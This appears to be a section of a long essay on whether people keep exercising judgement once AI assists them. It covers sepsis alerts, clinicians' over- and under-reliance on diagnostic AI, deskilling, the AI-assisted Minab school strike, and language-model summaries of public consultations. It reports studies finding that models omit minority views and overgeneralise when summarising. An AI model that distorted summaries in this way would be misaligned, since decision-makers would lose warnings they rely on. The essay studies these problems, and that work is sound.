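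Those are real improvements, but most alerts for rare problems are still false. At Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the encounters involved sepsis and the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the rest, so the formula gives a PPV of 13 per cent, which matches the study's finding. The workload also looks worse when researchers count predictions instead of patients, because the model recalculates the risk every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a PPV of 14.5 per cent by patient but only 4 per cent by prediction. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

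The alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Sending the alert to someone with time to respond

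Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, added a human check to deal with false alerts. Its Advance Alert Monitor calculates the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and nurses at a remote centre review the record before they contact the hospital's rapid response team. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. In the system's evaluation, patients who reached the alert threshold had a 16 per cent lower risk of death within 30 days, but the evaluation compared hospitals as they adopted the system and did not assign them at random. The nurses do the second check described in the earlier example. Reviewing alerts is their job, so the 18 hours don't reduce anyone's time at the bedside.

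RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses a more direct route. It uses Epic's Deterioration Index, which combines vital signs, laboratory results, age and nursing assessments, and alerts the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk category. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent after the hospitals introduced the system. The team was called in 37.5 per cent of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3 per cent, but transfers to intensive care did not rise.

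The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements could explain part of the fall, including the hospitals' staff training and reorganised response teams. An executive told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the project had shown that a full team needs to be available at all hours. Without that team, the same alerts would have gone to people who were busy elsewhere.

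A warning that reaches the right person can also speed up a single step of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which the warning also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours.

An alert that prompts action can also do harm. The SCREEN trial introduced a sepsis alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, adding groups of wards in random order. It alerted nurses and doctors when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Critical Care Reviews reports that, among 60,055 admissions, 3.2 per cent of patients died with the alerts and 3.1 per cent without them. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with the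 alerts. That result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the trial ran through the pandemic and more patients had COVID-19 in the alert periods.

Staff acknowledged nearly three-quarters of the visible alerts and gave more of the flagged patients fluids and new antibiotics. But patients in the alert group were more likely to start kidney dialysis and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. False alerts may have led staff to treat some of these patients unnecessarily. A high response rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people are using their judgement well.

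### Which features separate the successes from the failures

CONCERN succeeded with an icon that interrupts nobody, but a similar approach failed on an 85-bed heart ward, so avoiding interruptions does not guarantee success. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* set out the plan for the heart ward trial, in which some rooms had a display of risk calculated from continuous heart and breathing monitoring. The display did not improve patients' outcomes, although staff moved 11 per cent of patients into or out of rooms with displays, which weakened the comparison. Physiology is not always a poor basis for warnings, since Kaiser and RWJBarnabas both relied on it heavily.

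| System | Who receives the alert | Result | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Whole care team, as an icon | Fewer deaths as a first event | Randomised units |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, then response team | Fewer deaths | Staggered introduction |
| RWJBarnabas | Response team | Fewer deaths | Before and after |
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Fewer deaths only after adjustment; some harms | Random order of introduction |
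| Continuous vital signs | Ward nurses, then unit manager | Less time with low oxygen; no clear effect on deaths | Wards taking turns |
| Heart-ward display | Ward staff, on a screen | No improvement | Randomised rooms |

A stronger candidate explanation is whether anyone has the time and authority to respond. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas sent alerts to teams whose job is to treat deteriorating patients, while the continuous monitors mostly sent them to nurses already looking after a ward. Toyota's team leaders also fit this pattern.

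CONCERN is harder to explain, because its hospitals added no response team and changed no rules. It probably gave recipients information they lacked. For example, a doctor may not know that a nurse has checked a patient five times since midnight. The first Epic model, by contrast, often flagged patients whom doctors were already treating. The disruption from a false alert matters too. A mistaken yellow icon takes only a glance, but a mistaken call to a response team takes several people away from other patients, which is why Kaiser has nurses check alerts first.

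These comparisons involve different hospitals, patients and years, so they cannot show how much each feature contributes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a July 2026 review, reports that studies deal inconsistently with who receives an alert, what threshold triggers it and whether staff can manage the workload. A hospital group could separate these effects by using the same risk score everywhere and randomly assigning wards to send alerts to the bedside nurse, a remote nurse or the response team. It would need to count every death, including those in intensive care, and record how often staff examined a patient and rightly decided to do nothing.

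## Whether people keep judging once AI advises them

CONCERN's coloured icons leave the diagnosis to doctors and nurses. Other AI systems suggest a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or rejects. The rate at which doctors overrule the AI does not alone show whether they are still using their own judgement, so someone has to count separately how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong.

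### Counting good and bad reliance separately

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

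Combining the counts in the paper splits this gain by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The physicians became more accurate overall but worse at catching CORA's mistakes. Their average accuracy doesn't show the second change because CORA was wrong in only one decision in eight.

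Chanda and colleagues use two measures of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. The physicians did so in 110 of 171 cases, or 64 per cent. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. The physicians did so in 31 of 48 cases, or 65 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could lie between 51 and 78 per cent.

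Perfect judgement would score 100 per cent on both measures. Someone who always copies the machine scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians were therefore judging, but not very well. Self-reliance comes close to measuring whether judgement has been displaced, although it leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA both started out wrong, none of which ended in a right answer.

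A further calculation shows whether the person improves on the machine at all. Let $a$ be the machine's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right, and $o$ the share of its right answers that the person turns into wrong ones. Then:

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

This exceeds $a$ only if $c/o > a/(1-a)$. CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions, so to beat it the physicians had to correct its wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. They corrected 34 per cent of its wrong answers (31 decisions) and changed 10 per cent of its right ones (67 decisions), a ratio of a little over three. They therefore got 36 fewer decisions right than if they had copied CORA every time. With a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

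### Why adding a person often fails to improve on the machine

This result fits an older pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

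Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, but trials with doctors produced similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials, one on managing patients' care and one on diagnosis. In both, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. In the trial on managing care, doctors with AI also took longer.

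Doctors in these trials lost accuracy partly by rejecting good advice. Anyone who worries only about automation bias may recommend more scepticism to people who are already too sceptical on average.

### Trials of deliberately flawed advice

When an AI is usually right, researchers have few mistakes to study, so some have inserted errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to check their output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers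 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval of 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

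These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians' diagnoses worse than no advice would have. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic, although physicians should have found it easier to distrust than one that is rarely wrong.

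Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions helped raise the higher figures.

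*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulated study, which does have a baseline without AI. Among 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times more likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. Whether the support helps or harms overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong.

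### Results that point the other way

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI. Accuracy fell after the AI's help in 32 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists had adopted a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of those 32, or 0.2 per cent of all observations.

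At 0.2 per cent, few patients would be affected, but the figure is less reassuring about pathologists' judgement. The AI's prediction was wrong only 120 times, so the 12 harmful adoptions are 10 per cent of the cases where it could mislead. Even that may understate misplaced trust, since some of the 120 must have been cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. Still, a rate near 10 per cent is far better than the dermatologists' 17 abandoned answers out of 48. Pathologists can check a prediction against the tissue in front of them, whereas the dermatologists had only a written question and CORA's sources.

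Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists were copying assessments from a chatbot that had prepared their consultations. A classifier did little better than guessing when used to identify, from the doctors' notes, which doctors had received the chatbot's help. The notes also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it also suggests that the chatbot did not improve the doctors' decisions. It cannot show whether doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because the analysis did not separate right assessments from wrong ones.

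### Loss of skill among endoscopists

Someone who corrects the machine today may be unable to do so after a few years of relying on it. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the software for some patients but not others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

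The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. At that rate, doctors working without the software would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

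The study did not assign anyone at random, and three months is a surprisingly short time for an expert to lose a skill. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients examined without the software may have differed from earlier ones. The doctors' habits may also have changed temporarily, since a doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when there is none. That would matter just as much to the patient, but a few days of unaided work might correct it, whereas lost skill could take months to rebuild.

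A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software for a year, then have all of them work without it on comparable patients. It should continue long enough to show whether any decline reverses.

### Remedies and what they cost

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice have at least formed their own view of the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but people liked them least. Deciding first doesn't eliminate over-reliance, because every physician in the CORA study did so and they still gave up right answers. In the more recent of the two trials summarised by *AI Consilium*, doctors benefited whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

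The main advantage of having staff answer before they see the AI's advice may be the record it leaves. An organisation that stores both the first answer and the final one can calculate both measures of reliance once it learns the right answer. If staff see the advice immediately, nobody can tell later what they would have decided without it. But answering first makes staff spend time on cases they could have approved at a glance.

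**Explanations and citations.** Citations helped physicians accept CORA's right answers. Physicians who had been wrong switched to CORA's right answer 77 per cent of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 35 per cent of cases (8 of 23) if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 92 per cent (23 of 25) if they did not.

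Apparent support was still useful overall, since it accompanied 93 corrections compared with those 15 harmful reversals. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the physicians may have seen support in a source because the answer already seemed plausible. Other evidence on explanations is discouraging. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

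**Showing uncertainty.** A machine could display how likely its answer is to be right, so that people know which answers to check most carefully. In an early test on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence score made people follow the advice more selectively, but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. The participants knew little that the machine did not, so even when they rightly doubted its answer, they had no better one. Confidence scores should work better where people can find out more for themselves, for example by making a phone call or examining a patient, but they fail when the machine gives a wrong answer a high score.

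**Training and lighter workloads.** The 20 hours of training in Pakistan did not prevent harm, and without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can tell how much the training reduced it. Workload probably matters more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip checking an automated system when they have a lot to think about. Giving people fewer cases costs money, and organisations usually adopt AI to save money.

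Airport security staff regularly see weapons that software has inserted into X-ray images of harmless bags. An organisation could similarly plant known errors in AI advice to measure how many its reviewers catch. If a reviewer checks 200 recommendations a day, planting four errors a day adds 2 per cent to the work and provides 100 test cases in 25 working days. If the reviewer catches 60 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

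Seeding errors may also improve attention by making errors less rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. But someone must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, and the planted errors must resemble the AI's own, or the test will measure how well staff recognise planted ones. Seeding also tests only for kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

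Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice to keep skills from fading. Based on the CORA study's figures, deciding one case in ten without the machine would produce about 1.2 more wrong decisions in every hundred, because accuracy on those cases would be 12 percentage points lower. An organisation can avoid most of these extra errors by having a person decide alone, then compare their answer with the machine's before anyone acts. That isn't possible when a decision takes effect immediately, and people may not try as hard if they know a second answer is coming.

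### When it is reasonable to follow the machine

If a machine is more accurate than a person, and the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the person should follow it. In 219 decisions in the CORA study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first, and CORA was right in 171 of them (78 per cent). The physicians were right to trust CORA's answers less when they thought no citation supported them, but they distrusted them too much, since even then CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25.

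Some doctors go further. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, as Medical Economics describes it, they argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together. Human oversight could then make care worse. This agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings. Requiring a doctor's approval where AI does better alone would protect the doctor's role at the patient's expense.

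The argument holds for tasks like those in the trials, where the right answer was known and the machine had been tested on similar cases. Most organisations know much less about their machine's accuracy. If a supplier reports 90 per cent accuracy, that figure comes from past cases, and the machine may do worse on this year's.

Staff who always follow an AI's advice would not notice if it became less accurate. If its accuracy on yes-or-no decisions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, its errors would double, but the record would still show complete agreement. Suppose instead that staff recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, were right 70 per cent of the time, and made their errors independently of it. Disagreement would then rise from 34 to 38 per cent. An organisation would need about 2,000 cases from each period to be fairly sure of such a small change, but it would have a warning.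 It can therefore be worth having staff judge cases as a check on the AI, even where their judgement should not decide the individual case.

Complete deference also repeats the same errors across organisations that use the same model. Ten clinics that rely on their own doctors make different mistakes, so a patient can get a useful second opinion at another clinic. If all ten defer to one model, the second opinion will repeat the model's errors. Accuracy scores also don't determine which errors are worse. A model that predicts well which patients will benefit from surgery cannot settle how much pain a particular patient should accept for the chance of a longer life.

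People have the least reason to defer to a machine when they could easily find out something missing from its data, such as what now stands on a piece of land.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

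Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a report carried by Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war. The public account of how the US military chose the target therefore rests largely on unnamed officials, who disagree about AI's role.

Accounts of the Minab school strike mostly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that for years satellite images had shown a playground, dividing walls and separate entrances. Some analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military.

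EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Maven Smart System then recommended the site as a target. Maven, software made by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps to plan strikes. It had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

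Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, emphasises human responsibility. It points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, though this is only his assessment.

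Petraeus is probably right, but that does not settle the dispute, because a person can make the final decision without exercising any judgement. Palantir's defence is stronger, because if the database was wrong, a human planner who relied on it would also have put the school on the list. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That is a reason to be cautious about Maven generally, but even a perfect image recogniser would have made the same mistake given a mislabelled record.

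One report is hard to explain by automation bias alone. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. They would have both trusted the recommendation and dismissed the alert because checking would have slowed them down.

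AI therefore most plausibly contributed by speeding up the strikes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, with Maven's help. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. But commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day and whether anyone could skip an alert, so much of the responsibility is theirs even if staff did trust Maven too much.

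AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a proposal for software that would compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like this and so don't get them. But officials had reportedly ignored several alerts already, and they might have ignored this one too.

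The unpublished findings could settle much of this if they record whether the officers who approved the strike saw the alerts, how long they had to decide, and what happened to other targets with the same warning. Minab would look like a lapse in a working review system if officers had sent many of those targets back for checking, but if they had sent back almost none, human approval was probably a formality for the whole list.

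## Whether language models can condense feedback without losing what matters

Language models can sort and summarise comments from staff, customers or citizens within hours, which could bring one person's warning to somebody with the power to act on it. But a summary has to leave out most of what people wrote, and that may include the warning. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient, but a minister who receives a two-page summary of 50,000 comments has much less evidence to check it against.

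### How twelve safety reports disappear

Suppose a bus company receives 5,000 passenger comments, and 12 of them report that a rear door closed on somebody and did not reopen. The company analyses the comments in the usual five steps.

| Step | What happens | What becomes of the 12 door reports |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting themes | A model reads the comments in batches of 100 and lists subjects that recur | If a theme needs three mentions in one batch, the doors have about an 8 per cent chance of becoming one |
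| Assigning comments | The model matches each comment to the listed themes | The reports go under "condition of buses", with remarks about dirty seats |
| Counting | Software ranks the themes by frequency | Even as a separate theme, the doors would account for 0.24 per cent of comments |
| Summarising | The model describes the ten most common themes | The summary does not mention the doors |
| Human checking | Staff read a random sample of 120 comments | The sample has a 25 per cent chance of including even one report |

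Even if the summary accurately reports what most passengers wrote, it fails because the number of people who mention a problem is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which describes software the British ministry uses on public consultations, recommends a sample of 120 as a starting point for 5,000 responses with 15 themes. That sample size is realistic, but the calculation assumes that every theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses. Staff would have to read about 1,100 comments to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of the door reports.

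The company can avoid the problem by screening for severity separately. It asks the model whether each comment describes something that could injure a person, regardless of how many others mention it. If the model flags 11 of the 12 reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other comments, somebody has 61 comments to read, which takes about half an hour at 30 seconds each. Most are false alarms, but a single genuine report is enough to send an engineer to inspect the doors.

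### The Consult trial in Scotland

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse public consultations. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the tool's first trial on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* lists 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations among the respondents.

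Consult drew up a long list of themes for each of six questions and then condensed each list. Four officials revised the condensed lists over several rounds. For instance, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each. A language model then assigned responses to the themes, and six officials checked the assignments, typically taking 23 seconds per response.

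Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision ($P$), the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall ($R$), the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If Consult assigns theme A to a response and the reviewer assigns A and C, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The average F1 in Scotland was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. In an earlier trial, comparing two people's themes with each other gave an F1 of 0.81.

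The ranking of themes changed little, and Makinson and colleagues consider ranking more important for policy than exact counts. In their example question, however, Consult placed theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the review, B led by 329 to 250. Although each theme moved only one place, a minister who asked for the most common view would have received a different answer.

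Consult did much worse with responses that fitted none of the themes. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of these changes were reviewers' mistakes, or a way to mark negative responses. But the reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had contained most of the missing themes. Consult and the officials had dropped them when they shortened the list.

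The Incubator's next version let officials start from the long list. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a trial on disability benefits in which reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5 per cent of responses. The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list missed no common theme. But 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in that part of the trial is about 3,200. Consult could not choose "None of the above" itself, so only a human reader could notice that a response did not fit the list. The comparison of rankings also left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. At the bus company, that cutoff would exclude any theme with fewer than 250 mentions.

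### What agreement with human reviewers shows

Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer in the benefits trial, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator infers that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started with its answers and edited them. Reviewers left 73 per cent of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each do this independently and never make the same edit, each agrees with Consult 73 per cent of the time, but they agree with each other only 53 per cent of the time ($0.73^2$). Consult would therefore look closer to both reviewers than they were to each other even if every edit corrected a mistake.

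The scores could also vary widely. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers on responses that people sent through a campaign website, then 0.86 against a single reviewer in the next phase. The Incubator calls this encouraging but does not explain the increase.

The transport ministry's tool gives a better idea of how much reviewers' starting point matters. It scored 0.75 when people had coded the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when researchers edited its answers. The two tests used different questions, so the gap does not exactly measure anchoring (people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see). Only the first test is independent evidence of accuracy.

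Even the blind results depend on who the tool was compared with. The Department for Transport measured agreement using kappa, which corrects for chance. On eight questions coded by crowd workers, the tool agreed with each worker slightly more than the workers agreed with each other. On the one question that two of the department's researchers coded independently, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between them and the tool. That comparison covered only 50 responses, but it suggests that crowd workers are an easy standard to meet.

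Consult's best-known figure comes from a review of the water industry. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. It agreed with human analysts 83 per cent of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. According to Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*, the 83 per cent counts agreement with one *or* both teams. A third human team that agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5 per cent of the time. Most of Consult's apparent advantage could therefore come from being compared with two teams instead of one.

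Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, or about 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish reviewers' pace, checking every response would have taken more than 300 hours. The UK government says that officials will always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them. For a consultation this large, that must mean checking how only a small share of the responses were sorted.

A high average score is also weak evidence that a tool codes rare comments correctly. If a tool coded 4,988 of the bus company's comments correctly and got all 12 door reports wrong, its F1 score would still be 0.9976.

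The transport ministry's tool has a separate channel for "golden insights", rare themes that may matter a great deal for policy. In a consultation about driving tests, which drew an average of 25,600 responses per question, the final lists had about 64 golden insights per question. The ministry reports that across its live pilots the tool found 90 per cent of the 749 golden insights that officials eventually approved. But officials made the approved list by editing the tool's list and reading a random sample of responses, and a random sample seldom contains a rare theme that the tool has missed. A more convincing test would plant 12 invented safety reports among 5,000 real comments and check whether they reached someone who could act on them. Neither the ministry nor the Incubator reports such a test.

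### What summaries leave out

A written summary gives readers less to check than a record of sorted comments does, and several studies have found regular patterns in what models leave out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two subjects, tariffs and how AI changes life. It scored, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by 18 models captured each opinion. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Scores for randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002.

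The bias is therefore real but modest. A trained model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The study also had no summaries written by people, who might have neglected the same opinions. Its most useful finding for an organisation may be that the people who felt alone in their views were mostly not the people whose ideas were unusual. Asking staff whether they hold a minority view will therefore miss many of the rare observations.

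Summaries can also make a claim broader than the evidence for it. "Seven of the 40 drivers at the north depot have nearly fallen asleep at the wheel" might become "Drivers report tiredness", which leaves out the place, the number and the danger. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. For medical articles, the odds of a summary containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for the models as for experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made such generalisations more likely. Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the original abstracts. The latest tests date from March 2025, so current models may do better.

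Later studies suggest that models still tend to merge and omit material, so anyone who asks one for a one-page summary also leaves it to choose what to keep. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model grouped material into fewer and larger themes than human analysts did. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which models and people agreed on about 80 per cent of themes, but models did less well where a theme depended on context or culture. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) tested models' own answers on political issues and found that none covered more than 58.4 per cent of the listed arguments, even when allowed 1,000 words. Tighter limits reduced coverage further, and the arguments that models kept leaned libertarian and, more weakly,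 left-wing.

Evaluators in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) preferred a model's labels to a person's 61 per cent of the time, without knowing which had labelled the material. The study suggests that polished wording may explain the preference.

Human analysts also lose rare comments. The transport ministry's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, but even a sample of 200 would have only a 39 per cent chance of including any of the bus company's 12 door reports. A model that reads all 5,000 comments could pick them up, though what it does with them depends largely on its instructions.

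One remedy is to classify opinions first and then give the model a sample from each group. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), this produced summaries that better reflected the range of opinion. It would help keep the views of a minority that the organisation already knows about, but the sample could still miss a rare fault that has no category of its own.

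People also learn things from reading the comments that they would not learn from a summary. Researchers in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) worried that skipping the manual work would leave them unfamiliar with their material. Officials in the Scottish trial, however, valued the time saved because they could use it to decide what to do next. A manager could keep some of both benefits by reading 50 randomly chosen comments before opening the summary.

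### Language models as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, Shalizi and two colleagues argued in 2025 that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute develops the comparison between these models and markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a census condenses households into categories. Large societies could not function without such simplifications, but each discards information, and the choice of what to discard helps some people at others' expense.

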